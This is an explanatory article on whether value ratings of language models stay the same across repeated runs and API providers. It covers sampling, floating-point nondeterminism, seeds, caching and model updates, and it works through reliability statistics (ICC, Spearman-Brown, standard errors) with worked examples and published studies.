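# Reliability of rating-based value measurements of language models across repeated runs and API providers

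## What is a rating-based value measurement, and what happens in one run?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. People ask such models for advice and opinions, and the replies favour some values over others. Researchers want to measure these leanings to compare models or to check whether a change in training has shifted them. One simple method is the rating-based value measurement, in which the researcher sends the model an item (a single statement, outcome or text) and asks for a number on a fixed scale. The researcher does this for many items, usually with several repetitions, and averages the numbers to get the score.

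The method comes from psychology, where people fill in questionnaires of the same form. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) cites Miotto and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 a personality test and a values test in 2022.

### Rating oneself and rating a text

In many studies, the model rates how much it agrees with a statement. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 30-item test of how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. One care item is "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", which the model must rate from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge particular acts instead. One prompt describes a girl laughing at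 another student who forgets her lines in a school play, and the model rates how wrong this is from 0 to 4. Kirgis used 116 such vignettes that Clifford and colleagues had already given to a representative sample of Americans, so the models' ratings can be compared with human averages.

Other studies use a model as a judge, which rates how strongly a text written by a person or another model expresses some value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models score texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). In a typical example from one of their datasets, the text is "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game" and the value is achievement, one of the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which much of this research uses.

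Judges use very different scales. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, allow only 0, 0.5 and 1 for each of 19 Schwartz values, while the judge prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses words, from "Strongly Opposes" through "Neutral" to "Strongly Aligns". A coarse scale makes it easier to get the same answer twice but hides differences that a finer scale would show.

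Researchers treat a self-rating as a measurement of the model that produced it. When a judge rates a text, they use the rating to measure the text, so they count the judge's own bias as error.

Researchers can also measure values with forced choice or ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed models two outcomes, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders, repeated the question, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the difference between the two means enters the formula, so forced choices cannot show whether a model would endorse either option on its own. Ratings can show this, and they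 take fewer queries. One pass over the study's 500 outcomes would need 500 ratings, but the outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers queried only a selection. But a model can rate nearly everything 6 out of 7, which reveals little about its priorities. Ranking extends the comparison to longer lists, and Kim and colleagues found that rankings varied less than ratings from one judge model to another.

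### One call, from prompt to score

In the 100-call example, an invented measurement, a researcher wants to know whether a model gives more weight to protecting animals or to protecting property. She writes 20 statements, ten on each subject. One about animals is "It is wrong to keep hens in small cages so that eggs cost less", and one about property is "It is wrong to keep a lost wallet, even if the owner is rich". The model rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

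A run is one complete pass through the 20 items, and she does five runs, which makes 100 calls. A call is one request to an API (the interface through which her program reaches the model) and whatever comes back. A cell holds the five ratings of one item from the same model under the same conditions, so she ends up with 20 cells. The call for the hen statement in the first run goes as follows.

A run starts with a prompt that contains an instruction, the statement, the seven answer options and a closing line such as "Your answer:". Jung and colleagues built their prompts this way, with one item in each so that earlier items wouldn't influence later ones. They worded the instruction strictly to reduce refusals. Prompt choices that look neutral can still change the rating. When they reversed the order of the answer options on a sexism questionnaire, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same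 answer only 19% of the time. Replacing the final colon with a question mark left 98% of its answers on that questionnaire unchanged.

The prompt may then go to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, a service that forwards each call to one of several providers. A provider is the company whose servers run the model, which may not be the company that developed it. If the developer has published the model's weights, many providers can offer the model under the same name. Two calls from the same run may therefore reach different servers, with different software, numerical precision or default settings.

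Researchers can avoid part of this by running models themselves. Jung and colleagues ran their 15 open models on their own graphics processors and used a commercial service only for two of Google's Gemini models. Kirgis sent every question as a separate call through a survey tool and left temperature and similar parameters at each provider's default. Defaults can differ between providers, so some of the differences Kirgis reports between companies' models could come from the settings.

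On the server, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at a setting of 0 the software always takes the most likely one. The top_p setting limits the draw to the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches the chosen value.

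Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 10% chance of rating the hen statement 4, a 60% chance of rating it 5 and a 30% chance of rating it 6. Other settings would change the ratings as follows.

| Setting | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 6 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 5.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 5.17 |
| Temperature 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
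| Temperature 1, top_p 0.8 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 5.33 |

So temperature affects the average rating as well as the spread. At temperature 0, the researcher would probably get a 5 in all five runs, and she couldn't tell from her data that a 6 had been a serious possibility.

Some providers report token probabilities, so researchers can calculate an expected rating from a single call. Kirgis did this for the xAI models and for the OpenAI models that do not reason before answering, multiplying each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and adding the products. The published formula does not divide by the sum of the three probabilities, so if they add up to only 95%, the result is 5% lower than the weighted average of those three ratings. For all other models, Kirgis averaged ten separate queries, which avoids this error.

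Many current models generate reasoning, often hidden from the user, before replying. A reasoning-effort setting or a token budget controls how long this reasoning may be. The model also samples the reasoning token by token, so different considerations can come up in two calls, and the final digit depends on which ones do. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting.

Even without a reasoning mode, the order of the reply matters because each new token depends on the tokens before it. Kirgis asked for the number first and allowed a comment on the next line, so the comment could not affect the rating. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a piece of advice matched a given action, and asked for a short explanation before the verdict, which could affect the result.

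The output limit caps the number of tokens that a call may generate. A bare "5" needs very few, but on many APIs the reasoning also counts towards the limit, so the model can use up a seemingly generous limit before it writes the digit. Raising the limit adds little expense if the model stops by itself after the number.

The API usually returns a reply with some data about the call, but sometimes there is no reply because the provider refused the request or the server failed. The researcher's program then has to find the rating in the reply. Jung and colleagues used a regular expression, a rule that searches text for a pattern, to extract the number of the chosen option. They checked 100 outputs per model by hand, and the rule had worked in at least 98% of them for every model. They counted a missing value for a refusal as a success, which seems right, since a refusal contains no rating.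 A careless rule can be much less accurate. If the reply is "On the scale from 1 to 7, I would say 6", a program that takes the first digit records a 1.

The last step is to average the ratings. In the 100-call example, each run gives an animal score, the mean of ten ratings, and a property score, the mean of the other ten. If the researcher had included statements worded the opposite way ("Cheap eggs matter more than the comfort of hens"), she would first have to reverse those ratings by replacing each rating r with 8 − r. Averaging reduces errors from earlier steps but doesn't remove them. The 6 that the program misread as a 1 lowers that run's animal score by 0.5 and the five-run average by 0.1. If the same misreading happens in all five runs, the average also falls by 0.5, and the runs still agree with each other.

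### Reliability and validity

Reliability loosely means getting the same answer again. More exactly, it is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured rather than noise. Validity means that the scores measure what the researcher says they measure, which in this case is a value.

Psychologists use "reliability" for several kinds of agreement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists agreement across repeated administrations, across equivalent prompts, and among items that address the same construct. The five runs of the 100-call example test only agreement across repetitions. A model could give identical ratings in all five runs and still change them when the answer options are reversed.

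How to check validity depends on what the rating is for. Lin requires less of a model used as a research tool than of one whose own psychology is being studied. The standard for a model that judges texts is fairly clear, because researchers can compare its ratings with people's ratings of the same texts. Self-ratings have no such standard, so the natural check is whether they predict what the model does elsewhere. Jung and colleagues' results on that check are discouraging.

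The researchers compared models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with reference letters that the same models wrote for men and women. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models. One explanation they offer is that blunt statements about women trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not. Still, as theory predicts, models that scored higher on the sexism questionnaire also tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47).

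The letter test counts words from lists, and its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" but not "his", so letters about women score higher partly for grammatical reasons. The finding is also limited to one task per questionnaire and to models from 2025 or earlier. Still, it shows that one cannot assume the ratings are valid. If a model has learned to answer 1 to any statement that sounds sexist, its rating will be almost perfectly stable but may be unrelated to how it writes letters.

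Instability is harder to interpret because it can be an artefact of the prompt or a finding about the model. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that models gave less consistent answers on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Among the controversial topics, both chat-trained models and human participants were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. Moore and colleagues compared answers across paraphrases and related questions, and asked for a choice of stances instead of a rating. It seems plausible that the pattern carries over to repeated ratings of one statement, but they did not test this.

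In the 100-call example, suppose the hen statement gets 2, 6, 3, 6 and 2 in the five runs while the other 19 cells hardly vary. A server fault would probably have affected more than one item, so it is more likely that the model has no settled answer on caged hens or that the statement is ambiguous. A researcher who keeps only the averages would miss this variation, because these ratings average 3.8, the same as ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3.

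## Why can the same request get a different rating each time?

At any temperature above 0, the rating usually varies because the software draws it at random. Suppose a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 0.50, 6 a probability of 0.48 and 4 a probability of 0.02. At temperature 1, the software draws from exactly these probabilities, so 100 calls return about 50 fives, 48 sixes and two fours. Two calls agree only about 48% of the time (0.50² + 0.48² + 0.02²), and five calls all return the same rating only about 6% of the time.

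Ratings of the same request vary, as expected, because each call draws one rating from the model's distribution of possible ratings. Over very many calls, the ratings average 5.46, with a standard deviation of 0.54. More calls bring the observed average closer to 5.46.

At temperature 0, every call should return 5, which would remove the scatter and lower the average by nearly half a point. Some calls may still return a 6.

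### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that servers commonly use for language models. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078125 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

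If the numbers were always added in the same order, the rounding errors would be the same every time, and so would the replies. But a server handles requests from many users together, in a batch. Its graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into blocks, add up each block and then combine the results. The way they split the sums can depend on the batch size, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. So the rating of the hen statement can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server that always took the most likely token, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed.

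Most rounding errors don't change the reply, because the most likely token is usually much more likely than the others. In the example above, however, "5" and "6" have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, so z, the number from which the software calculates a token's probability, is only 0.041 higher for "5". If rounding raises z for "6" by 0.05, the rating at temperature 0 changes from 5 to 6. At temperature 1, the same error would move the expected rating only from 5.46 to 5.47. Temperature 0 removes the sampling variance but makes the rating much more sensitive to rounding when two tokens are nearly tied.

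Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the main cause is the changing batch size, not parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers used to think. They sent one prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then they replaced the kernels (the small programs that carry out the calculations on the processor) with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation, at least on that server. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they write that servers with processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

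### How one different token changes a long reply

Rounding has more opportunities to change the rating if the model reasons before answering, because it can change any token of the reasoning as well as the rating itself. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing. The chance of at least one change in n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for a bare digit of one token and 86% for 2,000 tokens of reasoning. After the first change, the model continues from a different text. In response to the hen statement, one run might discuss suffering and another the price of eggs, and they may end with different ratings.

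Yuan and colleagues recorded such a flip. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the software picked "have". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a difference of 0.125 in z, which is exactly one step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step may have been enough to cause the flip.

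They measured how often this happens with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of which reason before answering. Each model solved maths and programming problems on 12 server set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The software always selected the most likely token. On 500 maths problems, more than 90% of the answers from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

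Many of these differences had no effect on the final answer. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 1.04 percentage points in BF16. On AIME'24, a set of competition problems, it was 9.15 points, compared with 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason first. AIME'24 has just 30 problems, though, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. The set-ups also differ in hardware, so repeated calls to one unchanging server would probably vary less.

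All of this evidence comes from capability benchmarks. The mechanism is the same for value ratings, but the effect may differ in size, because one wrong step can make the answer to a calculation wrong, while two quite different arguments about caged hens can both lead to a rating of 5.

Less reasoning can make the final answer less stable. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven commercial models whether documents about medical devices met certain requirements. He reached each model through two routes, which made 14 deployments, and sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days. He repeated the test with reasoning at its lowest setting on the eight deployments that allowed this. In seven of the eight, the label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine") changed across repeats on more prompts than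 before. For gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's own API, the number of such prompts rose from 14 to 42. These deployments ran at their default sampling settings, so the result mostly reflects sampling. One possible explanation is that a model that reasons first often reaches the same conclusion even when its steps differ, while a model that has to answer at once chooses when its probabilities are spread more evenly across the labels.

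### Can servers be made deterministic?

*Vosti* (2026) defines a system as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always produce the same values of z, down to the last bit, at every position of the reply. Two widely used open-source server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to meet this definition. In tests that *Vosti* reports, both modes still produced mismatches when the server divided the work on a prompt differently or reused stored results for part of it. Moving to other hardware can also change a reply, because batch-invariant kernels are still tied to one type of GPU (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026).

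Batch-invariant kernels can still help a great deal. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on his own server and sent it the 70 prompts from eight concurrent senders. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were identical to those from an earlier run that sent one request at a time. With ordinary kernels and the same model, prompts and hardware, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five.

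Deterministic processing is slower, but estimates of the slowdown vary widely, partly because the hardware and workloads differ. Suzuki's run took 18% longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 61.5% for Thinking Machines' first version and 34% for SGLang's. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token in the two programs' deterministic modes. A single deterministic request can also slow the others in its batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request out of 11 needed deterministic treatment, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell by 56%. This gives commercial providers a reason not to offer determinism to everyone.

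The slowdown may not stay this large. Xin and colleagues' own system keeps the fast kernels but stops the software from choosing between them based on the batch, and it took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. Researchers with their own hardware can also calculate in FP32, which makes differences rare without fixing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues found that this doubles memory use and running time, and proposed a version that cuts memory use by about a third by storing the weights in 16 bits.

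No commercial API in Suzuki's test returned the same output every time for all 70 prompts, and 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. Eight deployments rejected temperature 0, the setting meant to make output repeatable. The four Google deployments accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Its label changed on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon's, a difference that counts as a provider effect.

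Some systems are partial exceptions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test of five commercial models that return probabilities for fixed answers instead of text. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, returned identical probabilities both times for each of 50 requests, and the other four did so for 0% to 62% of their requests. However, Perplexity's documentation warns of occasional differences. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) credits a system called EigenAI with exact repetition on fixed GPU types, but that doesn't show that customers of any commercial API can rely on it. Researchers should assume they can't rely on exact repetition from the large general-purpose models.

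*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes identical output from a weaker requirement, a stable distribution of outputs. A researcher who averages repeated ratings to measure a model's values needs only the stable distribution. With a perfectly deterministic server at temperature 0, she would never see the 6 in the opening example. Determinism is more useful for comparisons. If she rewords the hen statement and the rating changes on a deterministic server, she knows that chance did not cause the change.

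### A judge that changes its verdict only near the threshold

The effect of rounding alone is hard to isolate in language models because they usually combine it with sampling. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes close to isolating it by testing a different kind of model. Jev, a commercial model, reads a text and a criterion and returns the probability that the text meets the criterion. It writes no text, so there are no tokens to sample. If the probability is at least 0.5, the verdict is "met".

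In a September 2026 test, Jev was run five times on 819 pairs, each made up of a chemistry answer and a criterion, and on 59 pairs from a medical benchmark. The five passes were interleaved and used three versions of the question, which took 2,250 requests. Every reply reported the same version, jev-1.13.0. Yet 2.9% of the chemistry pairs changed verdict at least once under one version of the question, and 3.3% did under another. All of these changes were on pairs whose mean probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

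The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts. Depending on the version of the question, only 4% to 36% of the chemistry pairs had the same probability in all five passes. Overall accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.93 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch did not establish the cause. Rounding would produce this pattern, but a customer cannot rule out that the company was running slightly different software on different machines under the same version number.

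*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that the probability changed by 0.014 on average, and by 0.07 at most, between two identical requests to Jev 1.14, a later version. A shift of 0.07 can reverse a verdict at a probability of 0.52 but not at 0.90. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the verdict changed in none of 96 repeated requests but in four of 48 requests with a reworded criterion.

These studies concern judgments of quality, with yes-or-no answers or a choice between two texts, so the 3% is weak evidence of how often a value rating would change. The threshold effect should also affect value ratings, because rounding to whole numbers creates thresholds. If the expected rating is 5.49 in one run and 5.51 in the next, the rounded ratings are 5 and 6. Researchers who can get the probabilities should therefore keep the unrounded rating.

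### What a seed does

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that sets the starting point of the software's random number generator. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the software makes the same draws. In the opening example, the software might turn a random number below 0.50 into a 5, one between 0.50 and 0.98 into a 6, and anything higher into a 4. If the seed produces 0.30, the rating is 5.

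The seed has no effect on the probabilities. The rounding error from before, which raised z for "6" by 0.05, would lower the probability of a 5 from 0.500 to 0.488. A draw of 0.30 would still give a 5, but a draw of 0.495 would now give a 6. For a single digit, this would happen in only about one draw in 80, so a seed makes replies more repeatable. A long chain of reasoning has a draw at every token, so it has many more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues add that a change in the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers. A seed also can't prevent a provider from changing the model or moving the call to another machine.

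Reusing a seed can also hide variance. If the researcher in the 100-call example uses the same seed for all five runs at temperature 1, she may get the same draw five times and conclude that the model is very consistent. To measure run-to-run variance, she needs a different seed for each run, or none. She should also check what "seed" means in other people's papers. Rao and Callison-Burch logged a seed that controlled how the answer options were shuffled, not how the model sampled.

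### Copied replies and changing models

A response cache stores a reply and returns a copy when the same request comes again. Many evaluation programs have one because it saves money when a crashed run has to start over, but it hides any variation between repeated runs. In the 100-call example, the first run would make 20 real calls and the other four would get 80 copies. Every cell would then contain five identical ratings, and the measured run-to-run variance would be zero.

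Rao and Callison-Burch used a program with such a cache. In a spot check, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, which runs only at temperature 1, judge 82 pairs twice, and they bypassed the cache the second time. The two verdicts agreed on 71 pairs. With the cache on, they would have agreed on all 82. In the main run, which used the cache, 12 of Luna's verdicts were copies from the spot check. This did little harm because the main run needed only one verdict per pair. *To Jev or Not to Jev* turned caching off for its repeated requests and gave the two runs different names.

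With prompt caching, the provider stores intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt so that the server doesn't have to repeat them for the next call. The model still generates a new reply each time, so the variance stays visible. Xin and colleagues list prompt caching among the things that can change how a server groups its additions, which can affect rounding. In Suzuki's data, replies through the OpenAI routes varied equally with and without a cached prompt, but one of the Google routes showed some association between caching and variation.

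Ratings can also vary because the provider has changed the model. A name such as "jev-latest" is an alias, which the company can point to a new version at any time. Rao and Callison-Burch used this alias in September, when it pointed to version 1.13.0. Version 1.14 came out in October, so the same program could then have measured a different model. Lin lists such silent updates among the reasons why psychological studies of language models fail to replicate. Researchers should therefore use and record a dated model snapshot where the provider offers one.

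Ratings can change even under a fixed model name. In Suzuki's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a label within a day, but on the second day, under the same name, one label was different through one route and two through the other. The full outputs also differed much more between days than within a day. Google may have updated the model or only the software that serves it, and a customer has no way to tell.

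A researcher who does all five runs within ten minutes will therefore miss any change between days. If she measures one model on Monday and another on Thursday, she may mistake such a change for a difference between the models. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with commercial models, reduced this risk by running any two methods it compared on the same day. In the 100-call example, the researcher could spread the five runs over several days and include every model she wants to compare in each run.

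## How is reliability calculated, and how many runs are enough?

Ratings vary for several reasons, and more runs reduce the variation from only some of them. To find out which, a researcher splits the variance of the ratings into components, one for each source. This is the central step of generalizability theory, one of three measurement theories that Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*.

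In the simplest version for one model, each rating is a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + provider effect + run error

The item effect is how far the model tends to rate a statement above or below its overall mean rating. The provider effect is how much one provider's servers raise or lower all the ratings. The run error is whatever changes when the researcher sends the same request to the same provider again. If the three are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer formula with terms for prompts, judges and temperatures, and for combinations such as a judge that is strict only on certain items. Providers could have combined effects too, for example if one raised only the ratings of statements about animals.

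For the 100-call example, suppose the variance is 1.0 between items and 0.5 between runs of the same item. Both numbers are invented, and the provider effect is left out for now.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from the variance between the things rated and the variance between runs:

ICC = between variance / (between variance + run variance)

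For the 20 items this is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67.

With real data, the researcher has to estimate both variances. Suppose a model rates three statements twice and gives 6 and 7 to the first, 4 and 4 to the second, and 2 and 1 to the third. The variances within these pairs are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the run variance is their average, 0.33. The mean ratings are 6.5, 4 and 1.5, and their variance is 6.25. Because each mean averages two ratings, this figure still includes half the run variance, or 0.17. Subtracting that leaves 6.08 for the real differences between statements. The ICC is 6.08 / (6.08 + 0.33), or 0.95. If the statements hardly differ, the subtraction can give a negative number, which means that the researcher can't tell the statements apart from these data.

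This is the one-way ICC, which treats the runs in a cell as interchangeable. If an overnight server change raises every rating in the third run by half a point, the one-way ICC counts that shift as noise.

Averaging k runs divides the run variance by k. Putting this into the definition gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the ICC of a single run:

ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

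For the 20 items, five runs raise the ICC from 0.67 to 0.91. Solving for k gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability r:

k = r / (1 − r) × run variance / between variance

For a target reliability of 0.80, r / (1 − r) is 4, so the number of runs needed is four times the ratio of the two variances. Żatuchin (2026) recommends this rule in *The Dice Roll Method*, using variances estimated from a small pilot. In the 100-call example, the rule gives 4 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 2, so two runs are enough to tell the items apart.

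Two runs may still be far too few to tell models apart, which is usually what people want to do. Suppose the researcher gives the 20 statements to many models and compares their mean ratings. With one run, the run variance of a mean over 20 items is 0.5 / 20, or 0.025. If the models' true means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC for models is 0.25 / 0.275, or 0.91. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the ICC is 0.01 / 0.035, or 0.29. The individual ratings are equally stable in both cases, but the ICC is lower in the second because the models differ less.

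So an ICC means little unless one knows which items it is meant to distinguish. In Żatuchin's data on how many brands a model names in its answer, reliability with five runs was 0.96 across 250 different questions, but 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. The 0.27 is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52), but a lower figure is expected because five versions of one question should get similar answers.

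### 241 models and one probability

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, applied these formulas to an unusually large set of models. He used a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each model had to give a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% interval around it, the most likely of four causes, and a short explanation.

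Kauk queried each model through the aggregator OpenRouter at every reasoning setting it offered, which made 666 combinations of model and setting. He did five runs on 6 November 2026, which cost about 35 US dollars. Of the 3,330 calls, 3,220 gave a valid answer. After exclusions, 241 models remained, and 648 combinations had the two or more valid answers that an ICC requires.

The models gave mostly similar answers. At their default settings, the mean probability was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%.

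The ICC across combinations was 0.54 for a single run, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.62. For the mean of five runs, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.85

which is the figure Kauk reports for the averages he analysed. For a reliability of 0.90, r / (1 − r) is 9, and the run variance is 0.46 / 0.54 of the between variance, so k is 7.7 and he would have needed eight runs. Three more runs would have cost roughly 21 dollars. Since the 0.54 is itself an estimate, the true requirement could be anywhere from six runs to eleven.

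The single-run ICC of 0.54 is low largely because the models agree with each other. Their default-setting estimates, most of which average five runs, have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the reliability of 0.85 holds for these estimates, single runs vary around their model's average with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the models had differed as much as the researchers, whose answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, the same run-to-run variation would have given a single-run ICC of 0.97. Among models released since 5 March 2026, the standard deviation was only 3.4 points. If these models vary as much between runs as the rest, their single-run ICC would be about 0.35.

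Five runs are plenty for Kauk's main finding, that the models cluster around 10%, but less adequate for ranking individual models. On the same rough figures, a five-run average has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Two models would therefore have to be about 5 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation, which is a large gap when the middle 90% of models span only 12 points.

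Kauk's run variance includes more than the model's own variation. His program shuffled the order of the four causes in the prompt for every call, so the five requests in a cell were not identical. OpenRouter also chose the provider for each call. For 60 of the 241 models, the valid answers came from more than one provider, and any differences between those providers added to the run variance. For the other 181, all valid answers came from one provider. If that provider consistently raised the model's estimates, the effect would look like a property of the model and would raise the ICC. Kauk did all five runs on one day, so the run variance doesn't include day-to-day changes.

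Kauk asked only one question, so there is no variance between items, and it asked for a probability rather than endorsement of a value. The same calculation can be used for value ratings, but the 0.54 can't be applied to them. Nearly all models may rate "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal" a 4 or a 5. An ICC across models could then be close to zero even though the ratings would be considered stable.

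### How precise is the average score?

A researcher who measures only one model needs the standard error of its score, because she can't calculate an ICC across models. The standard error is the typical distance between her result and the one she would get with unlimited data. Its size depends on what she wants to claim.

If a researcher wants to know how a model rates a fixed set of 20 statements, only the run variance creates uncertainty. With n items and R runs, the standard error of the mean rating is √(run variance / (n × R)). If the run variance is 0.5, the standard error falls from √(0.5 / 20), or 0.16, with one run to √(0.5 / 100), or 0.07, with five.

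If she wants to know how the model rates statements about animals and property in general, the 20 items are a sample, and another 20 would have produced a different mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for this case, √((between variance + run variance / R) / n). Going from one run to five reduces the standard error only from 0.27 to 0.23, and unlimited runs would leave it at 0.22.

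*New Report* (NIST, February 2026) makes the same distinction for capability benchmarks and warns that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. Researchers don't draw value questionnaire items at random from all possible statements, so treating the items as a sample is an idealisation. But a claim that a model "values animals more than property" covers more than the 20 sentences tested, so the larger standard error is more appropriate.

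Now add a provider effect with a variance of 0.1, so a typical provider shifts all 20 ratings together by about 0.3 points. If every call goes to the same provider, the shift is the same in every rating, so the full 0.1 stays in the variance of the mean however many runs she does.

| Design | Standard error, items a sample | Standard error, items fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no provider effect | 0.27 | 0.16 |
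| Five runs, no provider effect | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| One run, one provider | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Five runs, one provider | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited runs, one provider | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Five runs, each with a different provider | 0.27 | 0.16 |

For fixed items, sending the five runs to five providers instead of one halves the standard error with the same number of calls. A researcher who uses a single provider also can't detect the extra error from her data. Her five runs agree well with each other, so she calculates a standard error of 0.07, when the true figure is 0.32. If she only wants to describe that one endpoint, 0.07 is correct, because the provider's shift is then part of what she is measuring.

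The comparison she planned, animals against property, is safer than the overall mean because a shift that affects all 20 items equally cancels out when she subtracts the property score from the animal score. With fixed items and five runs, the standard error of that difference is 0.14, as long as any provider effect is the same for both subjects.

Messing's work on judges shows how large such a shared component can be. He had three models judge whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, disagreements about particular items another 16.7%, and variation between repeated calls less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only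 another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times that of the simplest design. In simulations based on other data, intervals that left out the shared components became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they kept shrinking while the shared error stayed the same. Messing's figures concern different judge models, which surely differ more than two providers serving the same model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't indicate how large a provider effect would be.

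### How much more runs can achieve

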